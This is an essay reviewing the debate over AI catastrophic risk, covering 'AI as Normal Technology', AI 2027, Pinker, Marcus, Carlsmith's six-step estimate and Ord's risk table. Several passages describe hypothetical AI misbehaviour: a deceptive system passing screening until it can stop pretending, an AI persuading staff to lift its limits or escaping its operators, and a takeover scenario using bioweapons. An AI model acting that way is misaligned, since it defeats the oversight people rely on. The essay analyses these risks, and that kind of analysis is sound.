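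These controls work whatever the agent wants, as long as it can't break into the other program or talk the staff into raising the limit. The authors therefore care a great deal about persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think human performance at both tasks is already close to the best possible.

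### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor put the main responsibility for preventing accidents on the companies that build and deploy AI. They argue that unreliable systems are bad for business, and that regulators can step in where the market gives too little incentive. They admit this might fail if one company grew so large that its mistakes brought down civilisation before bankrupting the company. They want to prevent that by keeping power decentralised.

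In an arms race, competitors cut corners on safety because those who are careful fall behind. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all did this until regulation made them bear the costs. Caution has helped self-driving car companies compete. Waymo, the most careful, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out worse, partly because it is much harder to prove that a news feed harmed someone than that a car did.

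The authors see little reason for countries to race each other into unsafe uses of AI, since the country that allows an accident suffers most of the damage. They argue that this is why countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. The argument is weaker for a system that escapes its operators, because it could spread abroad through the internet. The authors also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in any comparison between AI and war.

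Misuse is hard to prevent inside an AI model because the same request can be innocent or criminal. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is meant for customers or fraud victims. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of materials. They also want defenders to have powerful AI. Google, for instance, has used language models to find flaws in open-source software so that developers can fix them.

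The authors call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks. The usual thought experiment is an AI told to make paperclips that turns all the world's resources into them. They reply that nobody would give so much power to a system that took instructions so literally. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might steal them from the shop, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They argue that companies would give AI important work only after it had done well at less important work.

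This screening would catch a clumsy system much more reliably than a deceptive one, which could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem in which people have the advantage, because developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on outside controls if both fail. They and their critics disagree about whether people would keep that advantage over a system more capable than its examiners.

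### Resilience and the cost of drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the resulting harm, instead of trying to predict each danger. They recommend early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, all of which would help however AI develops. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

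They oppose nonproliferation, meaning restricting powerful AI to a few developers through measures such as licences and bans on open models. If AI is normal, its worst effects will come from people who use it to exploit or dominate others, and restrictions would concentrate power in fewer hands. The restrictions would also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Windows in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers would have the access needed to find such flaws.

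The paper acknowledges that restricting AI may entrench a few companies for no benefit, and that spreading it widely may leave a government unable to contain a superintelligence. It recommends building resilience for now and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult once people had downloaded open models.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson reopened the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asking whether AI is a normal technology. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that it would affect jobs slowly, but disagreed with them about its dangers, and thought that threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. They replied later that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argued that restricting nuclear weapons was feasible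 because the weapons need enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable bottleneck. They wrote that rivals and open models catch up within months, and that governments should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

In the same reply, they conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption may protect jobs without protecting anyone from an attack. Their case that misuse can be managed depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and on governments paying for resilience. They described the American government's record on resilience as "underwhelming", and blamed accumulated procedures and vetoes. Their argument that institutions are able to manage AI is therefore more convincing than any prediction that American institutions will do so.

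### A median outcome without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they decline to give probabilities for it or for the alternatives. If a hundred possible futures were ranked from mildest to worst, the median would be the same whether the ten worst were recessions or extinctions. Someone could therefore agree with everything they say about the median and also accept Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction.

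Their essay supports the argument that AI is manageable, but it gives no probability of AI catastrophe to compare with those of other hazards, so it can't show whether AI is a greater or smaller danger than a pandemic or a nuclear war. They do rank dangers within AI, arguing that inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy matter more than catastrophe, but that ranking depends on AI being a normal technology.

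"AI as Normal Technology" declines on principle to give probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no such record or precise model, so the paper treats published figures as personal judgements. It calls a risk speculative if the risk might actually be zero and research could settle the matter. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The paper argues that the risk of nuclear war is different because more observation won't remove the uncertainty.

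The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, doubts that the line is so clear. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which it published later in 2025 as a reply to the essay, the group pointed out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalled that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

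Even if the distinction between speculative and non-speculative risks holds, it is about how people might reduce their uncertainty, and a speculative risk can be the larger one. The distinction is a good reason to fund research, but it would be a reason to wait only if the research were sure to finish before the danger arrived. Nobody knows how long alignment researchers have, whereas astronomers had seven years to measure YR4's orbit.

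### How fast the boldest users move

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The group objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had measured adoption among the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an update, and the AI Futures Project noted that people went back to asking it factual questions once it returned. As evidence that professionals were also using AI without waiting for their institutions, the group cited one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

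In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that citing such figures confuses access with use. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

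This is a good answer about doctors, but the AI Futures Project was more concerned about governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works. It has no patients to protect and few regulators to satisfy, so the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply.

### Whether the limits hold

If AI companies automate their own research, each generation of AI could help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years and to overwhelm most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only show that AI has needed far more data than people. The group sees no reason for progress to stop at human level. In forecasting,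 for example, researchers have repeatedly found better forecasters and better ways to combine their predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this misunderstands their claim. They believe that better tools, including AI, make people better forecasters too, so biology doesn't fix human ability. They mainly reply that many of the limits on AI come from outside the AI system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of clinical trials. These often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and an AI can't skip them by redesigning itself in a laboratory.

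The example is convincing about cures but much less so about catastrophes. Society requires a new drug to pass a trial, but a weapon can work without one. Many outside limits are similar requirements to get permission, and they slow people who follow the rules more than people, or machines, that break them. Physical limits are more reassuring, since an AI still needs electricity, computer chips and some way to act on the world.

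Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to fail if recursive self-improvement happens. In November 2025 they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best people can, and that it would stop being normal if companies developed and deployed such a system within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

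### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project accepts that outside controls are useful while AI is about as capable as people. It doubts that they would work against a superintelligence, and compares the problem to defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password will stop most criminals but not a determined state agency. Agencies that face such opponents also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, and the group thinks people will need the same assurance about their AI systems.

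In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors was more cautious. All the signatories agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of anything critical, including nuclear weapons, data centres and technology companies.

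That agreement narrows the dispute to whether people will keep to the rule or, as Tegmark fears, gradually hand over their decisions to AI. Narayanan said in Seoul that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI was aligned. He wants to prevent it through policy and politics, and expects that to be hard. He and Tegmark fear similar futures, but Narayanan is more confident that people can avoid them.

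### The forecasts in late 2026

The adoption figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Census Bureau surveys reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 16% of American employees used it at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is similar to the period when factory owners had bought electric motors but hadn't yet rearranged their factories. But more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, so it has spread fastest in the part of the economy that includes its makers, as the AI Futures Project would expect.

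AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that exam-style benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, but that criticism applies less to a test made of paid jobs.

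The rise doesn't refute their thesis, which allows for rapid gains in ability. An agent that fails on most projects also needs someone to check its work. Narayanan and his colleagues found that leading models became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, improved by only five or ten percentage points. But if no gain in ability counts against the thesis, adoption is the main evidence left, and adoption figures could look reassuring until shortly before a catastrophe.

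Recent evidence counts against the prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they meant persuading people to act against their own interests, and that their original essay noted that people often give to charity willingly. Read that narrowly, the prediction is consistent with these results. But they had used the prediction to argue that people could resist an AI that tried to talk its way past their controls, and that is harder to believe when AI is better than professionals at getting strangers to donate.

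The forecasting prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" is hard to test. It compares AI with trained teams using simple automated tools, but the guide added that advances in AI may improve the human side too. As a team uses more AI, its success shows less about what people can do without it.

In a joint statement, they and their critics predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction has already failed in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Three months earlier, Narayanan had argued that AI was much better at tasks with checkable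 answers than at creative ones, and nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Although computers can check a proof, a person or an AI has to come up with it first.

AI research has been harder to automate. Narayanan's team planned to give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem from researchers' unpublished work, then ask those researchers to judge the results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported such a test on two problems. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in the title of an August newsletter essay that "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

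## The argument that AI catastrophe is far-fetched beside disease and violence

Narayanan and Kapoor won't say how likely an AI catastrophe is. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks it is remote and has ranked it below other dangers for years. In a 2018 essay for The Globe and Mail, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he called nuclear war and climate change real threats that nobody is close to solving. He compared annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, a fault in how old programs stored dates. Many people expected the bug to cripple the world's computers on 1 January 2000, but almost nothing happened.

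Pinker has since become more worried about AI, though not about extinction. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and called most doom scenarios "preposterous". But according to The Decoder, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He said he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wanted independent oversight.

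On 18 November Pinker signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all share one view of extinction. Pinker still attacked forecasts of an AI doomsday five days later in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and again that month on Shermer's podcast *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). His signature shows that he distrusts one company's conduct, which doesn't require believing that AI could end humanity.

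Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, also expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation inadequate, but he regards the end of humanity by 2030 as a fantasy (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

### The record of failed predictions

People have often predicted an end of civilisation that did not come, and the political scientist John Mueller thinks the fear of AI is the latest example. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, begins with a British prime minister who warned after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war. The Cold War then ended with hardly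 any fighting. Mueller says alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and have now settled on AI.

If such warnings nearly always fail, a new one deserves little trust until the people making it show why it is different. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Andrew Ng (2023), a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, drew a similar lesson from smaller panics, such as fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. These fears show that new technology alarms people, but hardly anyone expected lifts to cause human extinction, so they are weak evidence of how often predictions of extinction come true.

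A common reply is that only survivors can compile such a list. If humanity had faced five independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would have survived all five 59% of the time, and the survivors would always look back on five false alarms. This reply works for predictions of extinction, but not for Morgenthau's prediction of a third world war. Such a war would probably have left many people alive to record that he was right, so its absence is evidence that experts can be far too sure of disaster.

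Some predictions also fail because people act on them. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that without such limits two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with. Mueller quotes a New York Times editorial to the effect that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but people seldom decide to unless somebody has alarmed them first.

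One way to tell a false alarm from a useful warning is to look at what happened to people who ignored it. Pinker does this for Y2K. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble. Some may have been using software that suppliers had already fixed, but the comparison still suggests the danger was small. Nobody could run the same test on human extinction, because there would be no unaffected group.

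The record of failed predictions is a poor reason to rank AI below war. Most of Mueller's examples are predictions about war, so if their failure makes an AI catastrophe far-fetched, it makes a nuclear one far-fetched too. Mueller accepts this, and has argued for years that people also exaggerate the nuclear danger. Pinker calls the threat of nuclear war unmistakable, so he needs another reason to treat the two differently. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes the same pattern of failed technological apocalypses, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

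Mueller also complains that today's alarmists can't be proved wrong. Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent the war, and he turned out to be wrong. But if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave extinction a 10% chance can say that they were 90% right. Survival is only 1.11 times as likely if the chance of extinction is 0.1% rather than 10% (0.999 ÷ 0.9), so someone who started out undecided between the two forecasts would end up just 53% confident in the lower one. Mueller is right that the decade's outcome would settle almost nothing, but survival wouldn't refute a forecast of 0.1% either.

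Both sides make testable predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander lists times since 2019 when Pinker doubted that language models would improve much. In 2022 Marcus pointed to models that couldn't count three trophies on a table. Pinker guessed that making models larger wouldn't fix such failures, and Alexander argued that it would. It did, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander's success is a good reason to trust him over Pinker on the growth of AI's abilities, but it is weaker evidence about whether capable machines would kill anyone.

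### A chain of doubtful steps

An AI catastrophe requires several things to happen in turn, which is less likely than any one of them happening. In a 2023 dialogue quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complained that people who fear AI add dubious assumptions until their reasoning no longer rests on experience, and said that each assumption "exponentiates our ignorance".

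The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made such a calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered one route to disaster by 2070, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He split it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The table gives his figures beside two invented sets, one for someone more sceptical than he was and one for someone more worried.

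| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | More sceptical | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 80% |
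| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 0.26%** | **about 20%** |

Carlsmith's total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. The sceptic's is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.00256. The sceptic never cuts one of Carlsmith's figures by more than half, yet reaches a total 20 times smaller. As Pinker suggests, small disagreements about each step produce a large difference in the total. But the third set of figures is no more extreme than the sceptic's, and it raises the risk to one in five. Uncertainty about the steps means the total could be higher or lower, so it is no particular reason to think the risk is small.

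Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can easily make the total too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who gets through the first four stages has shown strengths that will help with the fifth, so the later chances should probably have been higher. A sceptic who uses Carlsmith's table has to estimate the chance that people would regain control after AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. That damage might shock governments into action, or it might show that they can't stop it.

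The calculation also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as deliberate misuse. If there were four independent routes, each with the sceptic's 0.26% probability, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (1 − 0.00256)⁴, or about 1%. A critic can make the same point about war, which can also start in many ways. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, doubling it in about a year. Such a large change gives people on both sides reason to doubt the exact figure.

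Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Pinker treats such figures as personal judgements. He wrote in 2018 that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* expressed the same suspicion more rudely, comparing the estimates at AI companies to late-night talk in a student dormitory. The criticism has some merit. But Pinker's essay also dismissed exotic threats as having "minuscule or unknown" probabilities, and an unknown probability could be large. If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, we cannot know that it is lower than the chance of a nuclear war.

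### Pinker's objections to the AI scenario

Pinker also objects to particular steps in the argument for catastrophe. In 2018 he argued that the fear that machines will want to dominate people confuses intelligence with a drive that humans acquired by evolution. LeCun makes the same argument, and the reply to both is that a machine could seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Pinker also considered a machine that does harm while pursuing a goal people gave it. He thought this would require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple instruction.

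This objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's case for screening, is weaker against a machine that passes its tests and gains influence gradually. A machine could also know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, just as people understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls explaining to Pinker, at a panel in Brussels in October 2017, the difference between a machine's final goals and the intermediate goals that serve them. Minutes later, he writes, Pinker made an objection that the explanation had already answered. Häggström accuses Pinker of letting a wish to paint a rosy picture of the world spoil his judgement, and recommends a long rebuttal by Phil Torres, now Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies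 existential risk.

Torres went through part of the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* almost sentence by sentence. Torres reported that Pinker had stripped at least two quotations from other scholars of their original meaning and had relied heavily on magazine articles instead of research. Torres also objected to Pinker's contrast between optimists and pessimists, because many people who study existential risk are enthusiastic about technology and were already trying to treat threats as problems to solve, as Pinker recommends.

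Häggström and Torres are opponents of Pinker with their own commitments, and Häggström's tone is hostile, but their criticisms are a good reason to check Pinker's account of what other people believe before relying on it. These criticisms don't affect his evidence about Y2K or the point that a long chain of assumptions is fragile.

### Known and unknown ways of killing

Sceptics find it much harder to learn how an AI would kill everyone than how viruses or nuclear weapons kill people. When pressed for details, Coxon mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who wrote the GZERO Media column, found this answer unclear and classed such events as crises that could kill people without ending civilisation.

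Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could stop anyone from unplugging them, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to every human's death. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its explanation weak. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines tend to know nothing about war.

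Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints. Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies, describes predictions of extinction as prophecies because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

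Yudkowsky's well-known reply is that a beginner playing chess against a world champion can't predict the champion's winning moves but can be sure of losing. The analogy justifies less confidence than it seems to, because champions have beaten beginners countless times, whereas humanity has never faced a superior machine. A chess player also sees the whole board. In the letter to Alexander, Pinker argued that any intelligent system can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. A machine designing a virus might have to test it, which takes time, equipment and living cells.

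Alexander answered that nobody needs a perfect theory of intelligence to see that each generation of models is better than the last. He cited Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a range of tests. He compared the doubts about intelligence to a joke paper's argument that machines could never be larger than humans because things can be large in so many ways. This is a good defence of the idea that AI can surpass people in general ability, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments. A cleverer scientist may need fewer experiments but would still need some.

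Some scenarios are detailed. In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker quotes this passage at the start of his November essay as an example of what he finds absurd. Critics who call a danger too vague to believe when it lacks details, and less likely with each detail added, can leave their opponents no way to make their case. It would be fairer to ask for one detailed story as evidence that the outcome is possible, and to judge the outcome's probability over all stories of that kind.

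In the ending of *AI 2027*, AI also uses a disease to kill people. If AI can use pathogens, then disease is one way it could cause a catastrophe, and the sceptic's contrast between known and unknown methods weakens. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies that people could make deadly viruses without AI, and that AI might also produce vaccines against them. Both points are true, but neither shows that AI leaves the danger unchanged. That depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether a vaccine arrives in time.

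Knowing how a hazard kills is a much better guide to smaller disasters than to extinction. A pandemic that kills millions is easy to believe in because several have happened. But knowing how a virus kills doesn't explain how it would reach the last isolated island, and biologists have almost as little evidence about how a virus could kill everyone as AI researchers have about how AI could. Marcus's challenge also applies only to extinction, not to a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

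### Where the fear comes from

People misjudge danger in some predictable ways. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that people rate a hazard as riskier when it is new, they can't see how it works, and they feel they have no control over it. AI meets all three conditions. Hammitt's comparison of airliners with cars illustrates the third, since drivers have control and airline passengers don't. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also cites the psychologist Tali Sharot's finding that people tend to be optimistic about their own future but pessimistic about society's.

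These habits could well explain why so many members of the public are nervous about AI, but they don't easily explain why Hubinger, Hinton and Bengio are. If Slovic's findings fully explained worry about AI, researchers should be the least worried people in the debate, because AI is familiar to those who have spent their careers building it, and those who work at AI companies have more control over it than anyone else.

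Critics therefore attribute the experts' belief in AI catastrophe to the peculiar group they belong to. In 2023 Pinker blamed the belief on a bad intellectual habit shared by parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. These are overlapping movements, one devoted to clear reasoning and the other to doing the most good with limited resources. He thought they had gone from preventing malaria to fantasizing about filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

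Others blame the industry. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that AI companies have exploited centuries of stories about thinking machines and encouraged a myth of geniuses whose creations are too clever for anyone else to understand. He says journalists then assume that the technology's makers know best. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng said that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their products to attract investors, and he shared LeCun's suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation. Bremmer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres.

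The commercial explanation does not fit the dates well. Ball himself notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the case in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that a company that wanted to spread this fear would be unlikely to discourage its employees from talking about it. He reports that most staff who speak publicly about existential risk have already left their companies, and that Robert O'Callahan had just resigned from Google because he thought AI was progressing too fast. These are anecdotes, and a company's publicists may want something different from its lawyers, but they fit sincere fear better than a marketing campaign.

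The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If a tobacco company's rival had paid for the first study of smoking and cancer, smoking would still cause cancer. But the origin does affect how much anyone should rely on the believers' word. If a thousand engineers learned to fear AI from the same few books and chose their jobs partly for that reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be. Marcus is also right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on epidemics or war. By the same standard, a psychologist and a science writer have no special authority on them either, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

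### Fatalism and distraction

The last argument is about the effects of fear, and it could hold even if the danger were real. Pinker wrote in 2018 that humanity has a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety. He argued that if people add AI and other exotic threats to the list, they may worry less about nuclear war, or decide that everything is hopeless and do nothing.

He also warned that false alarms can themselves cause disasters. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped start the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. Both examples show the harm that acting on weak evidence can do. But both also involved exaggerated fears of violence, so they are a poor reason to fear AI less and violence more.

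To support his claim about fatalism, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, published by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley in 2015. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed with a statement that the future looked grim and that people had to look after themselves and those they loved. About half of the whole sample agreed with that statement, but almost 80% agreed with a less fatalistic one, that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Many respondents must have agreed with both. Each respondent answered only once, so the survey can't show whether fear of disaster caused the fatalism.

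In *A detailed critique of one section*, Torres disputed Pinker's claim that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects. Torres cited an earlier book of their own that stressed how much good the future could contain and endorsed "conditional optimism". The economist Paul Romer uses that term for hope that depends on people taking action.

A narrower complaint is that fear of future AI distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Ng quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called talk of doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. He suspected that regulators who spend time preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy and competition law, which would cost technology companies more. The dispute became personal after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful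 systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a growing conflict in which people identify with concern about either present harms or future risks, as if nobody could care about both.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether concern about AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's immediate harms. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from changing a hypothesis to suit the results. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate harms, and others about its benefits. All then said how worried they were about various risks.

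The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. A poll that Mowshowitz quoted after Coxon's resignation shows a similar pattern. Some 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses within ten years.

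These results count against the idea that an ordinary reader has a fixed amount of worry about AI. They are weaker evidence about institutions. Reading a few headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage, and people can tell a survey they are worried without giving anything up, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for everything else. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask whether reading about AI made people worry less about pandemics or nuclear war, which was the trade-off that bothered Pinker.

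Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the warnings did a different kind of damage. In his view, people who announced the imminent arrival of all-powerful machines wanted to slow the race but accelerated it, because they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the American government that it had to have the technology. Pinker similarly remarked that many of those who drove the rush to release AI came from the community that had warned against it. But ChatGPT gained its users by being useful, and investors would probably have followed them without any talk of extinction. Nobody has measured how much investment the warnings attracted. If Marcus is right, the people most afraid of AI have made it more dangerous, which is a serious charge against their tactics but also a reason to worry more about AI, and so counts against dismissing catastrophe as far-fetched.

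## The argument that AI is a greater danger than pandemics and war

Pinker and Marcus compare AI with dangers that have already killed millions of people. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose pandemic estimate Broad and Metz cited, asks which dangers could permanently end humanity's prospects, and he ranks AI first. His book *The Precipice* (2020) gives his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each danger within a hundred years.

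| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human making, such as a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All dangers, including natural ones** | **1 in 6** |

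On these figures, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors that large could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, since AI could be 1 in 30 and pandemics 1 in 10. But AI at 1 in 30 would still be about 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war at 3 in 1,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that the true figures could differ from Ord's by a factor of ten or more.

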